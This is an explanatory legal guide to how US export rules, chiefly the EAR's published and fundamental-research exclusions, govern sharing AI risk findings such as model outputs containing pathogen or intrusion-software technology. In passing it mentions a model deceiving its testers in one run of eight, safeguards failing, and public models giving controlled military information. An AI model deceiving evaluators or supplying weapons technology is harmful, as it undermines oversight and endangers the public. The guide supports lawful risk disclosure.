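# Disclosing AI Risks Under US Export Controls: The Published-Information and Fundamental-Research Exclusions

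## What US export rules control and when AI risk information needs a license

US export controls are federal rules on what people may send or disclose to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They cover goods and some technical information, including information shared by email or phone. The main rules for civilian and dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR does not cover information that anyone can freely obtain, so, oddly, it can restrict sharing an AI risk finding privately more than publishing it. Suppose a researcher in Boston gets a language model to write working instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Posting the whole finding on a public website may be outside the EAR, but emailing the same pages to one health official in Brazil, so that nobody else sees them, may be an export that needs a license.

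Most information about AI risk would need no license even without the published-information and fundamental-research exclusions. Which information would need one depends on what the EAR controls and how a license requirement arises.

### The regulations and the agency behind them

Congress gave the Commerce Department its present authority over civilian and dual-use exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses that authority to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations (EAR, 15 CFR parts 730 to 774). According to the summary of the statute in *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), dual-use items have civilian uses as well as uses in warfare, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement.

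Congress drafted the Act broadly, but BIS has applied it to AI mostly through hardware such as advanced chips, and Cremean describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow. There is therefore no entry for "dangerous capabilities" or "AI risk". The relevant entries cover pathogens, hacking tools and ciphers. BIS wrote them without chatbots in mind, but they apply to a model's output just as they do to a laboratory notebook.

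Items that the State Department or the Energy Department exclusively controls are outside the EAR. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defense articles and their technical data, and its munitions list includes certain modified biological agents. The Energy Department controls information on producing special nuclear materials. A model output about turning a pathogen into a weapon or enriching uranium may therefore need permission from one of these departments rather than BIS.

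Under the 2018 Act (50 U.S.C. 4819), a willful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation (as adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

### Technology, export and release

In the EAR, *technology* means information necessary for the development, production, use or similar handling of an item, which can be a machine, a chemical, a living organism or a piece of software. A step-by-step protocol for growing a particular bacterium is technology, but a statement that a certain model can write such a protocol is not, because nobody could grow anything using the statement alone. Under part 734 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information that does not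 meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, apart from separate rules on foreign boycotts.

The definition of technology depends on what the information can be used for, and it doesn't require a human author. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analyzes the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. It argues that technology can include a model's outputs when they are necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, though Rozenshtein calls this reading only arguable. The reading seems hard to rebut for an output that works, because a working protocol is equally useful whether it comes from a chatbot or a microbiologist.

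Unverified output is harder to classify. A protocol with a fatal error is not necessary for producing anything. But an evaluator often cannot tell a wrong protocol from a right one without expert review, and testing it in a laboratory would not be a sensible way to check. The cautious course is to treat plausible, detailed output as technology until an expert says otherwise.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, the section of the EAR that defines the word, covers any sending or transmission of an item out of the United States. Emailing a file from Boston to Brasília is an export, and so is carrying it there on a laptop. The section also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, even if nothing leaves the country. Practitioners call this a *deemed export*.

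A *release* is an act that reveals the content. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, *Release*, covers visual inspection by a foreign person as well as oral and written exchanges. Reading a protocol aloud to a foreign person would count, as would leaving it open on a screen shared with them. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for its researchers, adds demonstrations and hands-on training to the examples. A deemed export requires that controlled content reach a foreign person, and the guide corrects the common mistake of thinking that the person's nationality is enough.

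An individual is a *foreign person* unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. A French reporter in New York on a press visa is a foreign person. Showing a document in New York to a French reporter with a green card is not an export, because that reporter is not a foreign person.

License requirements depend on the destination country, so a deemed export must be assigned one too. Under the EAR, it is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The ITAR is stricter and counts every country where the person holds or has held citizenship. BIS would therefore treat a scientist who was once an Iranian citizen and later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian, while the State Department would treat the same scientist as both Iranian and Canadian.

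According to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has historically seen no export when a company lets people abroad use software on a US server, as long as they cannot download the software and do not receive code, a license key or controlled technology. The condition about technology needs particular attention with a language model, because a foreign tester who types questions into the model receives text, and some of that text may itself be technology.

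### Three steps to a license requirement

Content that is subject to the EAR needs a license only if another part of the EAR requires one. A sender can determine in three steps whether a disclosure of AI risk information needs a license.

The sender first determines whether the content is "technology" as the EAR defines it. If it isn't, the EAR doesn't apply. Nobody can develop, produce or use an item with a report that a model deceived its testers in one run out of eight, a warning that a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run, or an employee's account of how managers overruled the safety team, so none of these is technology. A contract may still forbid the employee to make such statements.

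If the content is technology, the sender looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 1E001, for example, the 1 stands for the category of materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, and the E stands for technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but not covered by any ECCN is classified as EAR99. Instructions for making a better yogurt culture, say, would be EAR99 technology.

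The license requirement also depends on the recipient's country. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security (NS), chemical and biological weapons (CB) or anti-terrorism (AT), usually with a column number. The sender finds that column in the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for each country, and checks the recipient's row. A mark in the cell means that a license requirement applies. For a deemed export, the sender checks the row for the foreign person's country, even if the conversation takes place in the United States.

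EAR99 content has no column and can usually go to most destinations without a license. But Cremean notes that unlisted US-origin items are still subject to controls on particular end users and end uses. The yogurt instructions could still need a license for an embargoed destination such as Cuba or North Korea, for a company on BIS's list of restricted entities, or for a recipient the sender knows is working on biological weapons.

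The published exclusion covers unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. The fundamental-research exclusion covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Content that meets either test is not subject to the EAR, regardless of its place on the list or the reader's nationality. An exclusion matters in practice only when a license would otherwise be required. General warnings and most test scores do not need one. A sender needs an exclusion only for content that is detailed enough to help somebody make or use a listed item and is bound for a country that the list restricts.

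A sender who cannot classify an item may ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion. Under part 734, however, nobody may rely on the answer as a determination that the item is subject to the EAR. If BIS replies with an ECCN, the sender learns which entry fits the item, but not whether an exclusion had already removed the content from the regulations.

### The removal of the entry for model weights

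For nearly two years, the list had an entry specifically for AI models, ECCN 4E091. It covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The entry applied to models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations and required a license for every destination. Published weights were exempt.

The entry came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a framework for controlling chips and models that the Biden administration issued in its last days. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, says the rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and required companies to comply by May 15. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that BIS officials had instructions not to enforce the rule, so companies never had to comply. But the text stayed in the regulations, and the official online copy still showed 4E091 in August 2026.

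BIS formally removed the entry in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions the rule rescinds. The change is easy to miss because the rule mainly concerns foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips, and BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the weights entry. Interim final rules take effect before the public has commented on them. BIS is accepting comments on this one until January 19, 2027, so the details could still change.

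Unpublished weights no longer have their own entry and would ordinarily be EAR99. Removing the entry changes little for risk findings, because it covered the weights themselves, and a report that a model has a dangerous ability contains no weights. A risk report can still require a license because of the subject matter of the outputs it quotes.

### Entries that can still cover AI risk findings

Three groups of entries are worth checking in the August 2026 text of the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's continuously updated online edition of the list.

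ECCN 1E001 covers technology for the development or production of listed pathogens and toxins, chemical-weapons precursors, and many other materials. ECCN 1E351 covers technology for disposing of such biological agents and chemicals. Under the General Technology Note, both entries apply to technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled characteristics. A passage on the symptoms or treatment of a disease would not be production technology, even if the disease is on the list.

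For most of these agents, the reason for control is CB Column 2, which requires a license for every destination outside the Australia Group, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2005) explained when it moved an earlier set of entries there. The Australia Group is a forum of governments that keep export controls on a shared list of chemicals and biological agents. It has 42 participating countries and the European Union (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The United Kingdom, Japan and India are members, but China, Brazil and Singapore are not.

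Until December 2023, pathogen technology was under CB Column 1, so even a British or Canadian recipient needed a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) lifted that requirement for specified pathogens and toxins going to Australia Group members. BIS's *Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons* still requires a license for two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, to all destinations.

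Hacking tools come under Category 4, computers. ECCN 4E001 covers technology for developing "intrusion software" and technology for the software that generates, controls or delivers it. The EAR defines intrusion software as software made to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protective measures, and then to extract or alter data or make the computer run outside instructions. A prompt that gets a chatbot past its safeguards does not obviously fit that definition, but a detailed account of how to build the exploit that the chatbot then wrote might be covered. The entry does not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", both of which the EAR defines.

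The reason for control here is NS Column 1 of the Country Chart, which requires a license for every destination except Canada and, since an April 2024 rule for the AUKUS defense partnership, Australia and the United Kingdom.

Cryptography has its own entry, ECCN 5E002, which covers technology for developing, producing or using listed encryption products. The related product entries include tools for cryptanalysis, the breaking of ciphers, so a model's account of how to build such a tool is worth checking. Under a note that testers could overlook, 5E002 also includes technical data from procedures that evaluate how a product implements cryptographic functions. If an evaluator has a model examine a vendor's encryption module and records its inner workings, those results may be listed technology, though the model's score on a cryptography exam would not be.

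| Content | Entry | Main reason for control | Destinations that need a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing or producing most listed pathogens and toxins | 1E001 | CB Column 2 | All outside the Australia Group |
| Developing or producing ricin or saxitoxin | 1E001 | CB Column 1 | All |
| Disposing of listed agents or chemicals | 1E351 | CB Column 2, or Column 1 for the same two toxins | As above |
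| Developing intrusion software | 4E001 | NS Column 1 | All except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom |
| Developing, producing or using listed encryption products | 5E002 | NS Column 1 and a separate encryption control in § 742.15 | Most, though not Canada |

Every entry in the table also has an anti-terrorism control, which adds license requirements for only a few countries. License exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without an individual license, can lift some of the requirements.

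License requirements do not follow an intuitive ranking of danger. A German official can receive production technology for most listed pathogens without a license, but sending the same official technology for developing intrusion software requires one unless a license exception or an exclusion applies. Germany belongs to the Australia Group and controls the same pathogens under its own law, and BIS has given the Group's members favorable treatment for these pathogens. NS Column 1, the control that covers the intrusion software technology, does not exempt them as a group.

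### A report in three parts

A hypothetical evaluation report illustrates the steps. A nonprofit in San Francisco, staffed by US citizens, tests an unreleased language model and writes up its findings. The report is unclassified, no part of it falls under the ITAR, and none of it has been published. It has three parts.

Part A is about a page long and contains the main finding, which is that the model gives people without laboratory training substantial help toward producing a dangerous pathogen and that the model's safeguards failed in most attempts. Part A describes a risk but would not help anyone grow a pathogen, so it does not count as technology and the EAR does not apply to it. The nonprofit could send it to a ministry in Brasília or Beijing without an export license.

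Part B describes how the evaluators chose their tasks, in general terms how they worded the prompts, and how experts graded the answers. It also reports scores, which are the share of answers that passed. The scores are not technology, but some of the test methods might be, because "development" in the EAR includes testing prototypes, and a good test helps a developer build a model. But the list has no entry for ordinary language models or for ways of testing them, so part B is at most EAR99. It needs no license for most destinations, though the nonprofit would still need to check for embargoes and restricted recipients.

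This is true only if the methods are general. Test questions about laboratory work often come with an answer key, and a good answer key may contain the steps that the evaluators want to keep from the public. Such a key falls in the same category as the appendix, whichever section it appears in.

Part C is that appendix, and it reproduces model outputs that the nonprofit's experts judge to contain technology for producing a listed pathogen. The technology falls under entry 1E001, and the reason for control for this pathogen is CB Column 2. If the outputs had concerned ricin, CB Column 1 would apply, and exporting them to any foreign destination would require a license.

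Whether the appendix requires a license under the list depends on the destination country. The nonprofit can send it to a government testing body in London without one, because the United Kingdom is in the Australia Group. Sending it to the health ministry in Brasília does require a license. So does showing it in Washington to a Brazilian journalist who has no green card, because that is a deemed export to Brazil. Parts A and B could go to both Brazilian recipients without a license, provided that neither is a restricted party. To share the appendix with either Brazilian recipient, the nonprofit needs a license, a license exception or one of the two exclusions.

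## Making information public: the conditions of the published exclusion

The nonprofit could take its appendix outside the EAR by publishing it. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences, and unlimited distribution in any form, such as posting on a public website. The definition also covers manuscripts sent to editors and some other recipients, under separate conditions. Certain encryption software and computer files for making firearms stay under the EAR even after publication.

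The core of this wording comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a final rule effective September 1, 2016. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that removed the entry for model weights, amended part 734 again. Its summary covers chips and remote computing, with no mention of a change to the definition.

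Whether information counts as published does not depend on how dangerous it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained why in an answer about patents in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of frequently asked questions with the same title as the rule. Anyone can take information from a public patent and pass it on, so export controls could not restrict access to it. By that reasoning, even a working protocol for growing a pathogen meets the definition once it is public.

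### Who can get the information and what they may do with it

"Unclassified" here means that the government has not classified the information under Executive Order 13526, which governs national security secrets, or under a similar order. A company's "confidential" stamp does not make information classified, and a classified document remains classified even if someone posts it on the internet.

Availability depends on who may get the information, not on how many people read it. In the FAQ's factory tour example, technology that visitors see may count as published if the tour is open to all members of the public, including the company's competitors, and any fee is reasonably related to the cost. An AI company could similarly ask whether it would let a rival laboratory read a risk report.

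Material behind a paywall can count as published if anyone may pay for access. The subscription example covers any individual who wants to obtain or buy the material, and the current text sets no maximum price. Before 2016, the price could not exceed the cost of reproduction and distribution. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied that limit in questions and answers then kept in the regulations, where a consultancy spent about $500 to publish a manual and sold it to clients for about $15,000. BIS answered that the manual was subject to the EAR because its price exceeded the limit. BIS described the 2016 definition as having the same scope as the old one, which leaves some doubt about extreme prices. A $300 subscription open to everyone should qualify, but a report offered only to six selected firms does not, whatever its price.

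Information behind a sign-up page is still available to the public if the page lets everyone in. BIS treats a library as open to the public even if it controls entry to prevent theft or keep users safe, and a form that collects a name and an email address restricts access less than that. If staff review the sign-ups and turn people away, the page is a vetted-access portal, and the information is no longer available to the public.

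BIS allows conference organizers to be somewhat selective about who attends. A conference counts as open if anyone with the right technical background may come and take notes. Organizers can limit attendance as long as they admit the first applicants or choose people for their relevant scientific competence, experience or responsibility. In one of the FAQ's examples, scientists apply to attend and the organizers invite only the leading researchers in the field. BIS considers that conference open, but would not if the organizers banned all note-taking.

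Material on most vetted portals for dangerous content would not count as published, because the portals forbid users to pass it on. Even without that restriction, arguing that a portal admits everyone with relevant expertise would stretch guidance written for conferences and similar gatherings.

Such a ban is the clearest example of a restriction on further dissemination. Copyright does not count, and neither do ordinary property rights in the paper or disk that holds the information. Copyright may stop a reader from reproducing the author's text, but the reader can still explain the method to anyone, which a nondisclosure agreement would prevent. Someone who emails a PDF to 10,000 people on condition that they not share its contents has not published it.

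BIS regards university libraries as open to the public, but a thesis kept elsewhere in the university and not readily available in the library is unpublished. An evaluation report in a laboratory's internal archive is also unpublished, even if the staff call the archive a library.

| Form of sharing | Published? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter that anyone can buy | Yes | Any member of the public may subscribe |
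| Free page that asks for an email address | Yes | The page admits everyone |
| Portal for approved researchers | No | Staff choose the readers |
| Mailing list with selected members | No | The public cannot join |
| Mailing list that anyone can join | Yes, if members may pass messages on | Membership is open |
| Workshop that bans notes | No | Attendees cannot keep a record |
| Redacted report on a public website | The visible text only | The public cannot read the rest |

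A channel that the regulation does not list can still qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2015), explains that the examples after "such as" are representative and not exhaustive. A public code repository or an open video stream would therefore have to meet only the general test.

Internet posting is the easiest way to publish information, and also the easiest to abuse. One commenter on the proposed rule called it a "loophole" because the site could be obscure and the rule set no minimum duration for the posting. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS answered that technology published under § 734.7 is not subject to the EAR, and it added no minimum audience or duration. The site must still be available to the public. A file at an unguessable address that only one ministry knows probably doesn't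 meet that requirement, because sending the link is like emailing the file.

### Whether the first posting is itself an export

The definition covers technology that someone "has" made public, so the EAR controls the technology until then. Because the first posting sends it to readers in every country, a literal reading could make that posting an unlicensed export, even though the EAR stops controlling the technology a moment later.

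The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejects that reading. BIS says in its FAQ that a researcher needs no license to send a paper on listed technology to a publisher abroad, because the EAR does not cover technology "that is made public by the transaction in question". Posting a file on an open website is the clearest example of such a transaction. Another answer concerns researchers at government-owned centers whose unpublished work does not count as fundamental research. They need a license or a license exception to share it with foreign nationals, "except to publish or otherwise make the information public".

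The preamble to the 2016 rule is less direct. One commenter said the proposed definition seemed to let people remove technology from the EAR simply by publishing it. BIS replied, as it had to the complaint about a loophole, that published technology is outside the EAR. BIS did not discuss the moment of first posting, so the answer on timing depends on the FAQ.

An FAQ is guidance and has less legal weight than a regulation, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for years gave the same answer in a supplement to part 734 of the regulations. When BIS proposed removing the supplement in 2015, it said that questions and answers are illustrative and belong on a website. It then repeated the answer about timing there almost word for word. Under the current rules, BIS would have great difficulty treating an ordinary public posting as an illegal export.

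The answer covers only the transaction that makes the technology public. If the nonprofit posted part C at noon, an official in Brasília could download it at 12:05 without anyone needing a license. Emailing it to the same official at 11:55 would require a license, because the email would be a separate transaction that made nothing public. Under the public channels in § 734.7, a general plan to publish does not remove the license requirement. Intent to publish does matter for submissions to editors and similar recipients, and for fundamental research.

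### Leaks and posting without the owner's consent

Section 734.7 does not require the owner's consent to publication. A commenter on the 2016 rule wrote that the definition did not seem to address information posted by "someone other than the rightful owner". The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, and added only that other laws and regulations address such cases.

Leaked technology on an open website is probably published, although BIS has not said so explicitly and this reply could be read as leaving the question undecided. Under its text, the exclusion depends on availability and restrictions, and a file on an open website can meet both conditions whoever put it there. BIS's reason for leaving patents alone also applies to leaks, because a license requirement cannot keep people from a file that anyone can download.

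The FAQ supports this reading in a related case, where BIS told federally funded researchers that they may export papers for open conferences even if releasing them violates an agreement with the government sponsor. BIS is stricter about breaches of government controls under the fundamental-research exclusion, so a leaker should not assume that the two exclusions work alike.

Publication also does not excuse an earlier private transfer. Suppose a hacker in Brazil copies part C from the nonprofit's server and posts it a month later. Under the 2016 rule, the person who uses a password or breaks into a database to obtain technology causes its release, so the hacker's copying was an unlicensed release despite the later posting. The nonprofit, as an unwitting victim, is not responsible. It would be liable if it had conspired with the hacker, or put the file on the server knowing that the hacker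 would take it without a required license. After the posting, third parties could probably pass the text on without an export license.

Other laws still apply to the person who published. An employee who posts an AI company's unpublished test results may have broken a confidentiality agreement or disclosed a trade secret, and the company can sue whether or not the results are still subject to the EAR. Government contracts can also restrict publication. BIS's earlier questions and answers described a scientist whose Department of Energy grant required clearance before publication. Sending the paper to a journal was not subject to the EAR, but publishing in violation of the department's controls could lead to civil or criminal sanctions under other laws. Conversely, an owner's consent to a private disclosure abroad does not replace an export license.

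### Publishing part of a document

The exclusion applies to information, and a document can contain both published and unpublished information. In its answer on patents, BIS says that patented information is outside the EAR "to the extent it is disclosed" in the public record. Similarly, when researchers remove passages from a paper because of security concerns, BIS says that only the removed material becomes subject to the EAR, and the rest keeps its status as fundamental research. That answer concerns the fundamental-research exclusion, but the text of § 734.7 leads to the same result because nobody has made the removed passages available.

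Publishing a summary therefore does not extend the exclusion to an unpublished appendix. If a company announces that its model gave correct instructions for producing a toxin, only the announcement is published, and the instructions remain subject to any controls that already applied to them. The summary still qualifies as published if the company withholds the appendix, so the company does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

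After evaluators publish a report, a foreign official may call to ask them how the model solved a particular step. The evaluators can repeat or rephrase anything in the public version. But if they supply a temperature, quantity or correction that the public version omits, they may be releasing unpublished technology, even though the call is about a public report.

The same comparison can also help the sender. Some passages in an unpublished appendix may repeat material already in an open journal or a public patent, and the exclusion covers those passages even though the appendix is labeled "confidential." The evaluators would have to find the public source and check that it contains the same detail, because a textbook's general description of a technique does not make a complete protocol for using it public.

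### Whether a public model publishes its answers

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an AI company can't treat everything its model can produce as already public just because millions of people can use the model. A model's answer to a prompt goes to one recipient, but publication requires distribution to an unlimited audience.

The issue already arises in practice. The article describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, on publicly available models from four leading US developers. The testers asked straightforward questions about several categories of military items under the ITAR and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not manufacture anything to check whether the answers were accurate.

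BIS's guidance on consultants fits the article's argument. In one FAQ example, a foreign company asks a professor for advice on designing very small devices. If the advice releases technology that requires a license, the professor needs a license or an exception. Accepting every client who called would presumably make no difference, because each client would still receive private advice.

A library is a better comparison for the argument that a model's output is already published. A book on an open shelf is published even if nobody has ever borrowed it. If anyone can type the same simple question and reliably get the same protocol, the protocol looks about as available as the book. This argument is serious for a free model that answers predictably, but weaker for an answer that an expert obtained after two days of careful prompting, which another user might never reproduce. The book also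 exists before anyone asks for it, so a reader can check what it contains, while the model composes its answer on request and may produce a different one next time.

Just Security's reading fits the wording of § 734.7 better. The definition covers technology that someone has made available, which is hard to say of an answer that nobody has generated yet. Once a user posts the answer on an open website, it meets the definition like any other posting.

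The argument does not apply to answers that merely repeat public information. Just Security accepts that many outputs will qualify as published because developers train models largely on public text. New combinations are a harder case. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) warns that a model trained entirely on public data can still generate combinations and insights that may be new controlled information. Section 734.7 has no special rule for compilations. A sensible approach is to treat each published fact as uncontrolled and examine what the model added, such as the choice between two routes, the order of the steps or a fix for a step that usually fails, since that addition may be what makes a protocol work.

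Publishing a model's weights doesn't clearly make its answers published too. Openly posted weights can themselves meet the definition of "published", but people who download them still generate answers privately, and the public can read only the answers they post. Just Security's analysis doesn't cover open-weight models, so the point is less settled for them.

The government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 provides only indirect evidence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter treated remote access to the company's Mythos and Fable models as a release and required a license before any foreign person could access them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that offering a model to the public publishes whatever it can produce. But the letter controlled access to the models and did not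 identify the items that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

The department's view of remote access is in dispute. It departs from BIS's historical position, set out in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that the three opinions were still on BIS's website after the letter, and that a customer with employees in Canada had already sued to overturn the letter. The opinions do not cover users who receive technology, so they would not settle the status of a detailed protocol.

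### Publishing parts A, B and C

Part A, the one-page finding, is not technology, so publishing it does not change its export status. Part B was EAR99 at most, so posting its general methods and scores on an open website removes only the remaining license checks for embargoed destinations and restricted recipients. A separate EAR rule still prohibits US persons from providing services that they know may assist biological weapons development, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out. Before posting part B, the nonprofit should remove any detailed answer key and handle it like part C.

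Posting parts A and B does not change the status of part C. Bloomfield and colleagues say that confidential test results generally do not qualify as published, and the appendix is a clear example. If the nonprofit puts the appendix on a portal for approved biosecurity experts, the nonprofit still needs a license or an exception to give the Brazilian health ministry access, unless the fundamental-research exclusion applies. The same is true if it posts the appendix with every laboratory step redacted and emails the unredacted copy to the ministry.

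The argument from public models does not help either, because the model in the example has not been released to the public. Even if the developer later released it, and a Brazilian user might then get similar instructions from it, the nonprofit's appendix would remain unpublished. The evaluators could send the ministry any passages they had matched to public sources, but would need to remove whatever the model had added.

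Posting all of part C without conditions would take it outside the EAR. The ministry and anyone who wanted to grow the pathogen could then read it without a license.

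## Sending unpublished material to journalists, editors, reviewers and conference organizers

Before a newspaper or journal can publish an article, the author has to show it to an editor, who may be a foreign person or work abroad. Under section 734.7(a)(5), if someone submits material to a listed recipient and intends the information to become public if the recipient accepts it, the material counts as published even though the public cannot read it yet.

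In the eCFR text, the material can be a manuscript, presentation, dataset, formula, image, algorithm or any other "representation of knowledge". A file of model outputs can therefore qualify as well as an article can. The permitted recipients are:

- domestic or foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers of journals, magazines, newspapers or trade publications
- researchers conducting fundamental research
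- organizers of open conferences or other open gatherings

Conference organizers may also be foreign, as the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) confirmed in questions and answers printed in the 2001 edition of the regulations. But the conference must be open, so a paper sent to the organizers of a workshop that bans note-taking would not qualify.

Until 2016, the rule covered only papers sent to journal editors, journal reviewers and the organizers of open gatherings. The 2016 revision added newspapers, magazines, trade publications and co-authors. The short description in the University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* mentions only manuscripts sent to journals, so a researcher who relied on it would miss the change.

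BIS added researchers to the list to match a note in § 734.8, the section on fundamental research. Under the note, supplying controlled technology for use in fundamental research does not by itself exempt the technology from the EAR. BIS explained that the intention to publish is what matters. The nonprofit could probably send part C, its appendix of model outputs, to a university group in Brazil for a paper that would print the outputs. It could not rely on the rule if it asked the group to keep the laboratory steps secret.

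### When giving documents to a reporter is a deemed export

Giving material to a foreign journalist in the United States is a deemed export only if the material contains technology or source code subject to the EAR. Part A, the one-page finding, contains neither. If there is no plan to publish part C, showing it to a foreign reporter would be a deemed export, but a British reporter could see it without a license.

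For a release to occur, the reporter must also receive the content. In the 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and that a brief look at an item may reveal nothing. Handing over a sealed envelope or a locked file may still be an export, because the definition of export also covers "otherwise transferring" technology to a foreign person. BIS kept those words after a commenter called them confusing.

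### Four ways of giving part C to the press

In the table, all the recipients are in Washington. The editor and the first reporter are Brazilian citizens without green cards.

| Disclosure of part C | License needed? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Article containing the laboratory steps, submitted to a newspaper editor | No | "editors" and "newspapers" |
| Documents given to a reporter for publication | Unclear | "editors, or reviewers" and "accepted for publication" |
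| Documents given to the same reporter for background only | Yes | "with the intention" |
| The same documents given to a reporter who is a lawful permanent resident | No | "foreign person", in the definition of export |

The article is the clearest case, but the nonprofit must intend for the newspaper to print the steps, because the rule requires an intention to publish "such information", meaning the information submitted. If the article describes the finding in general terms and the nonprofit attaches part C so that the editor can check the facts, the article qualifies, but part C doesn't because nobody intends to print it.

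The rule does not mention reporters, so it is less clear whether it covers documents given to a reporter for publication. The Bureau of Export Administration's old questions don't mention reporters either, nor does BIS's explanation of the definition of "published" in the 2016 rule.

There is a reasonable argument that the rule covers reporters anyway. Newspapers often receive documents through reporters, and it would be odd if the nonprofit could send part C to a foreign editor but not to a reporter at the same newspaper. BIS has also said that the examples in § 734.7 are not exhaustive and that the EAR does not cover technology made public by the transaction in question. But extending the submission example by analogy is risky, because a submission reaches only a few people, while the other examples describe ways of reaching the public. Reporters also typically use a document to write a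 story, which may quote only two sentences of it, and rarely accept it for publication as a journal accepts a manuscript.

The argument for applying the exclusion is therefore fairly strong if the newspaper is considering printing part C in full, and weak if the reporter only wants source material. The nonprofit can remove the doubt about whether the recipient qualifies by submitting the documents to an editor. A reporter who writes the article with the nonprofit's staff might also qualify as a co-author, but one who only interviews them would not.

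The rule does not cover documents given only as background and not for publication. Giving part C to the Brazilian reporter on those terms requires a license, even if a story about the main finding appears the next day. Journalists often use "background" to mean that they may print the information without naming the source, so the word alone does not settle whether the rule applies. A source can stay anonymous and still intend the material to be published, but not if the reporter has promised to leave out the laboratory steps.

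A reporter may reasonably want to see a model's outputs before writing that it gave dangerous instructions, and the reporter and the nonprofit may both think that printing them would be reckless. If they agree not to publish the outputs, the nonprofit loses the exclusion for that material.

The newspaper could instead assign a reporter who is a US citizen or has a green card. Showing part C to that reporter in Washington is not an export, regardless of whether anyone plans to publish it. Emailing it to the same reporter on assignment in São Paulo would be an export, because the file leaves the United States. So would the reporter forwarding it from Washington to a researcher in Brazil for comment. A nonprofit that knew of such a plan in advance should not assume that the reporter's status protects it.

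### Whose intention counts and how to show it

The rule does not specify whose intention counts, but the most natural reading is that it means the submitter's. The wording before 2016 referred to an "understanding" that the papers would become public, which could suggest that the author and editor had to share it. Even under that wording, the Bureau of Export Administration told an author that no license was necessary "because you are submitting the paper to the editors with the intention" of publication. If the submitter's intention is what counts, a license is not required just because an editor privately expects to reject the article.

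Suppose an employee of the nonprofit sends part C to a newspaper editor against the director's orders. The employee intends publication, but the nonprofit does not. According to one of the old answers, an employer's restrictions on publication would change the result, although that answer cited the section on fundamental research. Under another, researchers could export papers for open conferences even in breach of an agreement with a government sponsor. Neither answer covered a leak to a newspaper, so an employee who relied on § 734.7(a)(5) would be taking a real risk.

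Section 734.7 does not list acceptable evidence that the sender intended publication. A cover letter offering the whole document for publication would be good evidence, since the sender wrote it before any dispute arose. A record that the sender's organization had cleared all the material for release would also help. Under one of the old answers on fundamental research, a company researcher could share results with a Vietnamese colleague before publication if the research had passed the company's review and the researcher was free to publish everything.

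A "not for publication" stamp or a request to destroy the file after reading would be evidence that the sender did not intend the material to be published. A nonprofit whose policy forbids publishing pathogen protocols would also have trouble claiming that it meant to publish one.

An embargo until a fixed date probably doesn't disqualify material from the exclusions. When BIS revised the fundamental-research exclusion in 2016, it dropped a proposed requirement that researchers be free to publish without delay, after a commenter pointed out that publication is often delayed for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. An embargo with no end date looks more like a decision not to publish.

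### If the outlet declines or publishes only part

Because the rule requires only an intention to publish "if accepted", a rejection should not turn the original submission into an illegal export. The nonprofit can then submit the article to another newspaper under the same rule. But the article is still unpublished, so the nonprofit needs a license to email it to the Brazilian health ministry just to inform officials there. Repeatedly submitting it to outlets certain to refuse would suggest that the nonprofit never expected publication and was using the rule to share part C privately.

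The rule does not address the copy an editor keeps after rejecting a draft. If an editor in São Paulo forwards that copy to a friend in another country, the editor is not submitting it for publication, and the transfer may be subject to the EAR.

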